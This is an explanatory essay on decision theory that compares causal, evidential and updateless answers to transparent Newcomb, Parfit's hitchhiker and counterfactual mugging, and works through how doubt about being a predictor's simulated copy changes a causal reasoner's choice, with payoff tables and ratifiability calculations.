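# Simulation uncertainty in transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging

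## What are the three problems, and why do causal and updateless reasoners answer them differently?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its rival theories agree about most everyday choices, but they disagree when someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction before the agent chooses. Newcomb's problem is the best-known example, and transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging are three harder problems related to it. In all of them, an agent benefits from being disposed to give up a small sum, but it has to do so when the sacrifice seems unable to achieve anything.

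The predictor is whoever makes the forecast. Many sources call the predictor Omega and imagine a superintelligence that never lies. A predictor could run a copy of the agent and watch what the copy does. The agent might then wonder whether it is the copy, but the standard answers don't take that doubt into account.

### Causal decision theory and the updateless policy

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects it expects to be best. The agent considers the states of the world that its act cannot influence, such as what is already in a box or how a coin has landed. It gives each state a probability in the light of everything it now knows, and works out what each act would yield in each state:

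expected value of act *a* = sum over states *K* of P(*K*) × value of doing *a* in *K*

The probabilities P(*K*) are the same for every act the agent considers. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, replaces them with the probability of *K* given that the agent does *a*, so an act can score well merely because it is a good sign. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) explains that an evidential reasoner takes the act it would be glad to hear it had taken, while a causal reasoner takes the act it expects to have a good physical effect.

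Both theories score single acts, and both score them by the agent's current beliefs. An updateless reasoner scores policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and the updateless policy (also called the ex ante optimal policy) is the one with the highest expected value judged before any observation comes in:

expected value of policy *π* = sum over possible worlds *w* of P(*w*) × value of *w* if the agent follows *π*

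Here P(*w*) is the agent's prior, the probability it initially gave to *w*. An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, because its policy can assign different acts to different observations. But it does not use an observation to eliminate possibilities before it chooses.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A small transparent box holds $1,000. A large opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor has an excellent record and has already left.

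Suppose a causal reasoner assigns probability *q* to the large box being full. Taking both boxes is then worth *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000, and taking only the large box is worth *q* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, so the causal reasoner takes both. An evidential reasoner treats the choice as evidence about whether the large box is full. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking only the large box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. An updateless reasoner gets the same two figures by comparing policies, and also takes only the large box.

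Causal theorists know that they end up poorer here. According to Yudkowsky, they reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, much as someone might pay people to believe that the sky is green. Causal and updateless theorists agree that an agent who can bind itself before the prediction should do so, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box, but they disagree about what an agent should do if it never had that chance.

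### Transparent Newcomb

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can also see inside the large box, which contains $1,000,000. The predictor fills the large box if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full.

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, points out that the predictor's rule cannot simply be to fill the large box for everyone who ends up leaving the small one. Some agent might take both boxes on seeing the large one full, but leave the small one on seeing the large one empty. Whether the predictor fills the large box or leaves it empty, that agent's choice breaks the rule. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) avoids this problem by having the predictor work out only what the agent would do if it saw the million. Drescher also has a stricter version, in which the predictor fills the large box only for an agent who would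 leave the small one whether the large one looked full or empty, and errs 1% of the time.

A causal reasoner who sees that the large box is full takes both boxes, because that yields $1,001,000 and leaving the small box yields $1,000,000. The evidential reasoner now takes both too, because it can already see the money and its choice gives it no further good news about the large box. According to Arbital, when it imagines taking both, it concludes that the predictor has made a mistake rather than that the box is really empty. The predictor knows this, so it hardly ever shows such an agent a full box.

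An updateless reasoner compares policies by their expected payoff before seeing the boxes. The predictor is again right 99% of the time. An agent who leaves the small box when the large one is full, and takes both when it is empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. An agent who always takes both can expect $11,000. The updateless reasoner therefore chooses the first policy, even though it means leaving a visible $1,000 behind when the large box is full.

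Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend that choice on behalf of a close relative of the updateless approach. One of their arguments relies on the standard economic principle that a fully rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something. An evidential reasoner violates this principle. It expects $990,000 when the large box is opaque and $11,000 when it is transparent, so it would pay a great deal not to see inside. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) adds that functional decision theory does better in the transparent problem than in the ordinary one. On the figures above, the improvement is ten dollars, which comes from taking the small box on the rare occasions when the agent can see that the predictor has made a mistake. The argument has less force against a causal reasoner, who takes both boxes in either problem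 and expects $11,000 each time. Against the causal reasoner, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on the plainer point that leaving the small box works.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's published referee report on their paper, argues that whether functional reasoners do better depends on what one compares. If a causal reasoner and a functional one both face a full box, or both face an empty one, the causal reasoner leaves with $1,000 more. The functional reasoner comes out ahead only if one also counts its greater chance of finding the box full. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent would want to count this, but denies that it settles what an agent already standing before the million should do. He adds that an environment could equally well punish functional reasoners. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdicts on these cases from neutral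 premises.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The hitchhiker case comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and offers a large reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying after he gets home would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

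Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide on the spot to keep his word. Nobody can decide to do something while knowing they will not do it, and a man who knows he is never self-denying knows he will not keep his word.

Later versions of Parfit's hitchhiker raise the stakes and make the driver a better predictor. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist expert at reading facial expressions. The fare is $100 from a cash machine in town, and the hitchhiker dies if Ekman drives on. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* sets the fare at $1,000 and suggests valuing the hitchhiker's life at $1,000,000, in line with transparent Newcomb. On those figures, a causal reasoner who has reached town compares $1,000,000 for keeping the money with $999,000 for paying. Nothing it does in town can put it back in the desert, so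 it refuses to pay. A driver who foresees this refusal never picks it up. An updateless reasoner compares policies. With a reliable driver, a policy of paying is worth $999,000 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so it pays.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same payoffs as transparent Newcomb, except that every outcome is $1,000 lower. Being rescued and paying yields $999,000, compared with $1,000,000 for taking only the full box. Being rescued and refusing to pay yields $1,000,000, compared with $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when one is full. Being abandoned yields nothing, compared with $1,000 when the box is empty. A constant difference cannot change which act is best, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both visible boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the problems are described. Transparent Newcomb draws attention to the money left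 behind, while the hitchhiker story draws attention to death in the desert and involves a promise, which has moral overtones that a box lacks.

Parfit held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it, and he did not conclude that paying is rational. In his example, a robber enters a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer move him. Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational but the raving that follows is not. A causal theorist can likewise say that it is rational for the hitchhiker to become trustworthy, if he can, but irrational to make the payment that results. Updateless reasoners don't treat the disposition and the act as separate questions. For them, choosing a policy is choosing what to do in town, so no drug is necessary. Yudkowsky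 adds that a causal reasoner who could rewrite itself and expected to meet such drivers would soon stop being a classical causal reasoner, which he counts against the theory.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an agent who is asked to pay but, unlike the rescued hitchhiker, has received nothing. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The predictor now appears, truthfully explains these rules, and reports that the coin came up tails.

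The causal reasoner keeps its $100, since paying has no effect except to make it $100 poorer. The evidential reasoner keeps it too, because no act of its own can be a sign that the coin really landed heads. The updateless reasoner goes back to the point before the toss, where heads and tails were equally likely. For a policy of paying, Nesov calculates:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth $0, so the updateless reasoner pays. With these payoffs, paying is the better policy as long as the prior probability of heads exceeds 1 in 101.

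Nesov ruled out the usual reasons for paying. The agent had no warning, so it could not have signed a contract that would fine it for refusing. The offer comes only once, so the agent can't pay now in the hope of heads next time. The coin also falls the same way in virtually all the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics allow, so the agent can't count on a copy of itself collecting the $10,000 in another world. In a reply to a reader, Nesov explained that he had wanted a case in which the correct decision, as he understood it, looks like losing.

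Counterfactual mugging had forerunners. A comment under Nesov's post points to one that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007, a puzzle by Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives a gold coin to anyone who would have given a beggar a penny. Unlike the agent in counterfactual mugging, this traveller may still meet the god on a later day. Drescher's stricter version of transparent Newcomb is also close. The agent may find the large box empty purely because of the predictor's 1% error rate, and Drescher argues that it should still leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky at first credited counterfactual mugging to Drescher, then corrected the attribution.

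One early reader objected that turning down a favourably priced lottery ticket before the draw is a mistake, but that buying the same ticket after it has lost would not repair it. The comparison captures the causal reasoner's view well but leaves out the predictor, since no lottery pays its winners according to whether they would have bought a losing ticket. Another early reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. This shows how much the updateless answer depends on the prior, because Nesov's figure of $4,950 assumes that nobody rewards refusers. If the agent initially gives probability *r* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *r* to meeting Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *r*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *r*, so paying is the better policy only while *r* is below about a third.

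### What the agent already knows

| Problem | What the agent knows when it chooses | Causal | Evidential | Updateless | Prior value of complying / refusing, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Not whether the large box is full | Takes both | Leaves small box | Leaves small box | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | The large box is full | Takes both | Takes both | Leaves small box | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |
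| Parfit's hitchhiker | It has reached town | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | $999,000 / $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin fell tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | $4,950 / $0 |

The evidential column changes after the first row because of what the agent sees before choosing. In ordinary Newcomb the forecast is still unknown, and causal and evidential reasoners disagree about whether the agent may treat its act as evidence about it. A full box or a completed rescue reveals the forecast, and the announcement of tails reveals which branch is real. Once the relevant state has probability 1 whatever the agent does, the causal and evidential formulas give the same result, and complying costs money in that state. Only a reasoner who still gives weight to the empty box, the desert or heads has a possible benefit to weigh against that cost.

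The sources usually assume a slightly fallible predictor in transparent Newcomb. If the predictor were perfect, an agent that saw a full box and considered taking both boxes would be considering something that cannot happen, and it is unclear what probabilities the agent should then use.

The mugging also differs from the other two problems in that the agent who pays doesn't receive the benefit. An agent that leaves the small box gets the million, and a hitchhiker who pays is alive to do it. An agent that pays Omega loses $100, and it would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging calls this a "mixed-upside" case and the others "all-upside". A reasoner can accept one kind but not the other. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, without an updateless component, leaves the small box in transparent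 Newcomb. But Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that he had no general theory that would pay the mugger, although he was sure that paying was right. He had no formal way to make an agent that already knows how the coin fell decide as if it did not know.

Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it each proposed a symmetrical variant meant to overcome that reluctance. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the opposite result. An updateless agent gains $9,900 either way, while an agent who considers only its own branch gets nothing. LessWrong presents this as showing that the branch that did not happen ought to matter. The variant does give a good reason to want a policy of paying in that game, since the payer gains on both heads and tails. In Nesov's game, an agent who pays on tails gets nothing back, so a critic can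 accept the lesson of the variant and still keep the $100 there.

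## How can doubt about being the simulation give a causal reason to take one box?

The causal case for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already filled the large box or left it empty, so nothing the agent does now can change what is inside. But if the predictor forecasts by running a copy of the agent, the copy chooses before the predictor decides whether to fill the box. If the copy has the same thoughts as the agent and sees the same boxes, whoever is facing the choice can't be sure they aren't the copy, whose choice causes the large box to be full or empty.

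### Aaronson's and Neal's argument

In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), a blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered doubt about being the simulation as a way to take one box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. In his example, an agent standing in front of the boxes remembers a summer camp, a counsellor called Andrew and some hidden candy bars. It counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and decides to take one box because the number is odd. To foresee this, a predictor would have to reproduce the memory and the counting. An agent could make its choice depend on any detail of its past, so Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can reliably predict this one choice can predict everything else about the agent too. He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future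 behaviour. By that definition, the predictor is running another copy of the agent. The agent can't find out whether it is the real one by pinching itself, because the copy does the same.

The statistician Radford Neal (2006) gave the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He mentions that the journal *Mind* had rejected a paper of his on the idea twenty years earlier. Neal writes that he would find the case for two boxes convincing if philosophers had not seemingly overlooked the question of how the predictor makes such accurate predictions. The only plausible method he can see is to measure the agent's brain in detail and simulate its thinking on a very powerful computer. He adds a premise from the philosophy of mind called functionalism, which holds that what makes something a mind is how it works, not what it is made of. If functionalism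 is true, the simulation is conscious, and the agent cannot know that it is not the simulation.

Neal uses this to answer an argument of Nozick's. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into both boxes and would advise taking both, whatever they contain. Neal replies that the friend may not exist, since the agent may be in a simulation that leaves the friend out. He adds that a friend who does exist and understands the situation would recommend taking only the large box.

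Nothing in this argument runs backwards in time. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student who came upon the idea independently, sets out the order of events in reply to a sceptical reader:

1. The predictor chooses an agent.
2. It scans the agent and starts a copy in an imitation of the game.
3. The copy chooses.
4. The predictor fills the real box or leaves it empty, according to what the copy did.
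5. The real agent chooses.

The choice at step 3 affects the box at step 4, but the choice at step 5 does not. The chooser doesn't know whether they are at step 3 or step 5. One commenter compared this to knowing from family lore that you descend from a famous person, but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. That kind of ignorance about who you are is not a problem for causal decision theory.

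Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the agent in the simulation argument can influence either the forecast or the physical act, but never both. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and its relatives instead treat a single decision as influencing both.

### What one-boxing is worth

Neal (2026) works through the case in detail in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The table below follows his and gives the real agent's payoff for each position the chooser might be in.

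| | Chooser is real; copy took one | Chooser is real; copy took both | Chooser is the copy; real agent will take one | Chooser is the copy; real agent will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

In the standard problem, only the first two columns exist, and taking both is better in each of them. The other two columns remove that dominance, so a causal reasoner has to weigh the positions by how likely they are. There is one real agent and one copy, and nothing to tell them apart, so Neal gives each position a probability of one half:

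0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The causal reasoner should therefore take one box. The two positions need not be equally likely, because with these prizes one-boxing is better whenever the agent's credence in being the copy is above 1 in 1,001.

The copy doesn't need to be perfect either. If *R* is the probability that the copy and the real agent make the same choice, Neal finds that the causal gain from taking one box is $499,500 for every value of *R*. An evidential reasoner calculates a gain of $999,000 × *R*, because it also treats its choice as evidence of what its counterpart does. When *R* is close to 1, that is about twice the causal gain. Neal explains that the causal reasoner is valuing one act, while two people are in this situation. If both take one box, the total gain is 2 × $499,500, or $999,000, which is also the difference between the $1,000,000 that a one-boxer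 receives from a perfect predictor and the $1,000 that a two-boxer receives.

One of Aaronson's readers suggested that the simulated agent should take one box so that the real one could take both. Aaronson answered that the two are the same person and will do the same thing. Many people would reject that claim, but the causal argument does not depend on it. The reader's plan fails because neither agent knows whether it is the simulated one. Neal treats the two as separate people making separate decisions, and $499,500 is the value of one of those decisions with the other held fixed.

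### When the predictor sometimes guesses

The obvious credence in being the simulation is one half when there is always exactly one copy, but the right credence is less obvious when the number of copies depends on chance. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a fair coin, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the large box if the copy takes one box. On heads it runs no simulation and fills the box with probability one half. The large box is therefore full with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, for an agent who takes one box, and 0.25 for an agent who takes both. Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

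An agent facing these boxes could be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the copy after tails. There are two well-known ways to divide its credence among these three possibilities.

Thirding makes the credence in each position proportional to the expected number of agents there who have the same observations. Each position has an expected half an agent in it, so each gets a credence of 1/3. Halving starts from the fact that the agent was bound to face the boxes however the coin landed, and concludes that facing them is no evidence about the coin. Heads and tails keep a probability of 1/2 each, and the half for tails is then split between the real agent and the copy, so the credence in being the copy is 1/4. The gains from taking one box are:

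thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

halving: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250

Both rules recommend one box, but only because the large prize is so much bigger than the small one. If the large box could hold only $2,500, one-boxing would still be the better policy in advance, with an expected payoff of $1,875 against $1,625 for two-boxing. A causal reasoner who uses thirding would still take one box, with an expected gain of about $167. One who uses halving would expect to lose $125 by taking one box, and so would take both. Thirding matches the better policy because it gives more weight to the side of the coin on which the agent chooses more often. The agent makes 1.5 choices on average, and multiplying the expected gain per choice by 1.5 gives $250, the advantage of the one-boxing policy.

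The dispute between the two rules comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which has the same structure. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug between the two wakings that makes her forget the first. Halvers think that when she wakes, she should assign probability 1/2 to heads, while thirders think she should assign 1/3.

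In his 2006 paper, Neal calls the arguments for 1/3 conclusive. If the experiment were repeated many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads. He also imagines that at every waking Beauty is offered a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Accepting every time wins $4 after tails and loses $3 after heads, so the policy is profitable. A causal reasoner who considers each bet separately accepts if her credence in heads is 1/3 and refuses if it is 1/2. This supports thirding as a guide to action for causal reasoners. A halver can reply that a credence should fit the evidence, whether or not it leads to profitable bets.

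### Ratifiable policies

So far the agent has been able to ignore what it expects to do in the other position, because in the table above the gain from taking one box is the same whether its counterpart takes one box or two. In general, though, an act's effects depend on what the agent does at its other decision points, so a causal reasoner needs some belief about those choices to evaluate the act.

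Cooper and colleagues deal with this by testing whole policies for stability. Suppose the agent expects to follow policy *π*, and let C(*s*) be its credence in being at decision point *s*. Then:

causal value of act *a*, given *π* = sum over decision points *s* of C(*s*) × expected payoff if the agent does *a* at *s* and follows *π* everywhere else

A policy is ratifiable if every act it might select has the highest causal value by this formula, so an agent who expects to follow the policy expects no gain from departing from it at any single decision. A policy can be random, such as taking one box with probability *p*. With one copy and one real agent, taking one box is the only ratifiable policy, because it is $499,500 better than taking both boxes, whatever the agent expects its counterpart to do.

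A variant in Neal's 2026 paper shows why the test is necessary. The predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority. The agent is then one of the copies with probability 3/4 and the real agent with probability 1/4. A copy's choice makes a difference only if the other two copies disagree. If every copy takes one box with probability *p*, this happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the gain from taking one box is:

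3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

Suppose an agent is certain that it always takes one box. The other two copies will never disagree, so its own choice can't affect the forecast, and the formula gives a loss of $250. The agent would do better to take both boxes this once, so the policy of always taking one box is not ratifiable.

Neal finds a stable policy very close to always taking one box, with a probability of one-boxing of about 0.99983. The other copies then disagree just often enough for the two terms to cancel, which leaves the agent indifferent. It would prefer to take both boxes if it expected to take one any more often, and to take one if it expected to do so slightly less often. The same probability is also best when judged from outside, yielding about eight cents more than the $1,000,000 from always taking one box.

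Eight cents hardly matters, but under the same formula, always taking both boxes is also ratifiable, and that policy earns only $1,000. An agent certain that it always takes both expects the other copies to do the same, and calculates that taking one would lose it $250. Cooper and colleagues warn that a problem can have several ratifiable policies, or none. Ratifiability rules out policies that a causal reasoner would abandon, but it is not enough to determine which remaining policy is best. So although a general theorem connects thirding with the updateless policy, a causal reasoner who chooses a ratifiable policy may still do poorly.

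### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the forecast comes from running a copy of the agent, that the copy can't tell it is a copy, and that it cares about the real agent's payoff.

Some of Aaronson's readers questioned whether the predictor has to run a copy of the agent. One objected that it needs to forecast only which box the agent will pick, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Another doubted that people, with their limited powers of computation, can base a choice on any aspect of their experience they like. Aaronson replied that the predictor needs to capture only the choice and whatever the choice might be sensitive to, but that this still creates another instance of the agent at the moment of choosing. His reply is strongest for agents who really do decide by counting letters. Someone who settled on two boxes years ago and never reconsiders is easy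 to predict without a copy. Neal accepts that a predictor could do fairly well using only statistics about groups of people, and thinks that the agent should take both boxes in that case.

The predictor has to simulate the agent's surroundings as well, or the copy could tell that it is a copy. Neal gives the example of a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation and changes the outcome. He doubts that anyone could copy a human perfectly, because an unknown quantum state cannot be duplicated without disturbing it, but he thinks a close copy may be possible in principle. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to duplicate exactly, but he sets that case aside as a different problem.

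Functionalism matters here too, because if simulated people had no consciousness, an agent who knew it was conscious would know it was real. Neal finds it strange that philosophers have discussed prediction by simulation without noticing the doubt it creates. For example, David Lewis, a leading defender of causal decision theory, wrote in 1979 that an atom-for-atom replica would be a good way to predict whether he would take his thousand.

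The assumption about what the copy cares about is the easiest to miss. The predictor will presumably shut the simulation down soon after it chooses, and the copy will never spend any money. Suppose that it cares only about its own fate. Its choice then makes no difference to anything it values, and the $1,000,000 drops out of the calculation:

0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$500

A causal reasoner with these preferences takes both boxes. Its copy does the same, so the predictor leaves the large box empty and the real agent gets $1,000. Neal agrees that causal reasoners who are selfish in this way should take both. But the copy only has to value a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent for one-boxing to come out ahead.

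The main reply is that the agent's goals were always about the real outcome. When a reader suggested that the agent might be living in a simulated world, Aaronson answered that even there its goal, by assumption, is to maximise the real person's expected earnings. Neal suggested in 2006 that the agent might have planned all along to give the money to charity. An agent who wants a charity to have $1,000,000 wants this just as much if it turns out to be the copy. Cooper and colleagues build the same assumption into their mathematics by applying a single utility function, defined over how the whole episode ends, at every decision point. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the assumption may be where the theory fails, but adds that anyone designing an agent would at least want it to behave this way.

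This reply works well for goals that can be stated without the word "I". It is less convincing for an agent who wants to be rich, since an exact copy of that agent would also want to be rich, and the real agent's money wouldn't make the copy rich. Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent. He argues that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares nothing for a near-duplicate should also care nothing for their own future self, and would then have no reason to want the money. An egoist who might be the copy could answer that their future self will develop from them and keep their body and their memories of today, whereas the real agent would only resemble them. If that difference justifies caring only about the future self, doubt about being the copy gives the egoist no causal reason to leave the $1,000.

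## What can an agent who already sees a full box still be unsure about?

If the predictor forecasts by simulation, an agent who sees $1,000,000 in the large box can still be unsure whether it is the real agent or the simulated copy. The copy sees a full box too, so seeing the money doesn't show that the predictor has already made its forecast and acted on it. The same doubt arises in ordinary Newcomb, where the agent can't see into the large box and nothing else it sees rules out being the copy.

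### What the predictor has to show the copy

To find out how an agent responds to a full box, the predictor has to show a full box to a simulated copy of the agent. It has to do this before deciding whether to put money in the real box, and for every agent, including those who would take both boxes and so never see a full one in reality.

Every simulated copy sees a full large box, and so does any real agent whose copy left the small box. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, a forum post, therefore replaces the premise that the agent sees a full box with the weaker premise that either the agent sees a full box or the predictor is simulating it seeing one. If the chooser is the copy, the million it sees is simulated. The real box is still empty, and the copy's choice will determine whether the predictor fills it.

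An agent who sees an empty large box can be sure it is real, because the predictor never shows the copy an empty box. Leaving the small box would therefore gain the agent nothing.

### The credence and the two values

Let *M* be the prize in the large box and *K* the amount in the small one. Let *p* be the probability, under the agent's policy, of leaving the small box behind when the large one is full. The predictor runs one simulation. If the policy is random, the simulated copy and the real agent randomise independently.

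The copy always sees a full box. The real agent sees one only if the copy left the small box, which happens with probability *p*. By thirding, an agent who sees a full box should have:

credence in being the simulation = 1 / (1 + *p*)

credence in being real = *p* / (1 + *p*)

Judged in advance, the large box will be full with probability *p*. The agent then gets *M*, and also gets *K* if it takes both, which has probability 1 − *p*. If the large box is empty, the agent gets *K*. The expected value of the policy is:

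*p* × [*M* + (1 − *p*)*K*] + (1 − *p*)*K* = *K* + *pM* − *p*²*K*

A causal reasoner who sees a full box has to consider both positions. If it is the copy and leaves the small box, the real agent will find a full box and get *M* + (1 − *p*)*K* on average. If the copy takes both, the real agent will get only *K*. Leaving the small box therefore gains *M* − *pK*. If the chooser is real, leaving the small box simply loses *K*. Weighting the two positions by their credences gives:

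causal gain from leaving *K* = (*M* − *pK*) / (1 + *p*) − *pK* / (1 + *p*) = (*M* − 2*pK*) / (1 + *p*)

The numerator of this fraction, *M* − 2*pK*, is also the rate at which the policy's expected value rises with *p*. This match follows from a theorem that Cooper and colleagues restate from Oesterheld and Conitzer. When an agent's choice matters only through exact copies of the agent, a policy is ratifiable under thirding exactly when shifting a little probability towards any other act would not raise the policy's value judged in advance. If the agent can make several observations, Cooper and colleagues apply the test to each one separately, holding the responses to the others fixed. Here the test applies to the response to a full box, and the agent always takes the small box when the large one is empty.

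The table gives the results for the usual prize and for a much smaller one, with $1,000 in the small box each time.

| *p* | Credence in being the simulation | Causal gain, *M* = $1,000,000 | Policy's value, *M* = $1,000,000 | Causal gain, *M* = $1,500 | Policy's value, *M* = $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | $666,000 | $500,750 | $333 | $1,500 |
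| 0.75 | 4/7 | $570,571 | $750,437.50 | $0 | $1,562.50 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $499,000 | $1,000,000 | −$250 | $1,500 |

### With a million in the large box

Suppose first that the agent is certain to leave the small box, so *p* = 1. Its copy will do the same, and the real agent will see a full box. One copy and one real agent see the same thing, so the credence in being the copy is 1/2:

0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000

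The causal reasoner has no reason to depart from its policy. The gain is $500 less than in ordinary Newcomb. A real agent who sees that the large box is empty will still take the small one, so the copy's choice is worth $999,000 instead of $1,000,000.

Now suppose the agent is certain to take both boxes, so *p* = 0. Its copy takes both, so the predictor leaves the real box empty and the real agent never sees a full one. If this agent does see a full box, it must conclude that it is the copy. The $1,000 in front of it is then not real, so it loses nothing by leaving the small box, and doing so causes the predictor to fill the real box. The real agent, who still takes both, will get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000. This gain of $1,000,000 gives a causal reasoner who was certain of taking both boxes a reason to leave the small one.

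With these prizes, *M* − 2*pK* is positive for every value of *p*, so always leaving the small box is the only ratifiable policy, and it is also the updateless policy. The causal reasoner reaches this policy while accepting that it sees a full box, because it doubts only whether the box is real.

A fallible predictor makes little difference. Suppose the predictor runs one copy but has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what the copy's choice calls for. A settled two-boxer who sees a full box might now be a real agent who has benefited from an error, but its credence in being the copy is still 1/1.01, or about 99%. It would gain about $970,000 by leaving the small box. An agent settled on leaving the small box has a credence of 1/1.99, or about 50%, in being the copy, and its gain from leaving the box is about $491,000.

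Making the large box transparent also weakens a bad equilibrium of ordinary Newcomb. When the predictor goes with the majority of three copies, an agent who always takes both boxes in the opaque version expects to lose money by leaving the small one. If that agent sees a full box in the transparent version, it knows that it is one of the copies and has no real money to lose. It still can't change the forecast alone, because it expects the other two copies to take both boxes. So taking both is still ratifiable, but only because the two acts tie. If the agent thinks there is even a small chance that another copy will leave the small box, leaving it becomes the better act.

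As in ordinary Newcomb, the argument depends on the copy caring about the real agent's payoff. If the copy cares only about itself, the first term of the causal gain disappears, leaving −*pK* / (1 + *p*). An agent who is certain to leave the small box then expects to lose $500 by doing so. An agent who is certain to take both boxes is indifferent, because it believes it is a copy with nothing to win or lose.

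### When the prize is less than twice the small box

The agreement between causal and updateless reasoners is less tidy when the large box holds only $1,500. An agent who always leaves the small box gets $1,500, and one who always takes both gets $1,000, so always leaving is the better of the two. But it is not ratifiable. An agent who expects to follow it has a credence of 1/2 in being the copy, whose choice is worth only $500 to the real agent:

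0.5 × $500 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$250

This agent would rather take both boxes. But always taking both isn't ratifiable either, because an agent who is certain to take both and sees a full box knows it is the copy, and it can gain $1,500 for the real agent by leaving the small box. A causal reasoner who must commit to one act with certainty will therefore want to switch, whichever act it picks.

The only stable policy is to leave the small box with probability 0.75. An agent who follows it and sees a full box has credence 4/7 that it is the copy. Leaving the small box gains $750 if the agent is the copy, counting the real agent's 25% chance of taking the small box as well, and taking it gains $1,000 if the agent is real. Since 4/7 × $750 equals 3/7 × $1,000, the agent is indifferent between the two acts and has no reason to change the odds. This policy also has the highest expected payoff in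 advance, $1,562.50. It does better than always leaving because in 3 cases out of 16 the copy leaves the small box and the real agent then takes both, for $2,500.

In general, no pure policy is ratifiable when *M* is less than 2*K*, and the best policy leaves the small box with probability *M*/(2*K*). The most awkward cases occur when *M* is between *K* and 2*K*. An agent choosing between the two pure policies would then want to be someone who always leaves the small box, but a causal reasoner who expected to do that would take both boxes.

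Mixing helps only if the copy's random choice is independent of the real agent's. Neal describes a person who decides by checking whether the digits of their phone number have an even sum. The result may feel random to them, but an accurate simulation would reproduce it. If the copy always matches the real agent, a policy of leaving the small box 75% of the time earns $1,500 three times in four and $1,000 otherwise, or $1,375 on average. Always leaving the small box is then best, at $1,500, but a causal reasoner certain to leave it would still expect to gain $250 by taking both just once. Cooper and colleagues prove that their general results also fail without independent randomisation.

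Nozick stipulated in 1969 that the predictor leaves the large box empty for anyone who randomises, so the 75% policy would earn at most $1,000. Neal sees no motive for this restriction and compares it to penalising anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

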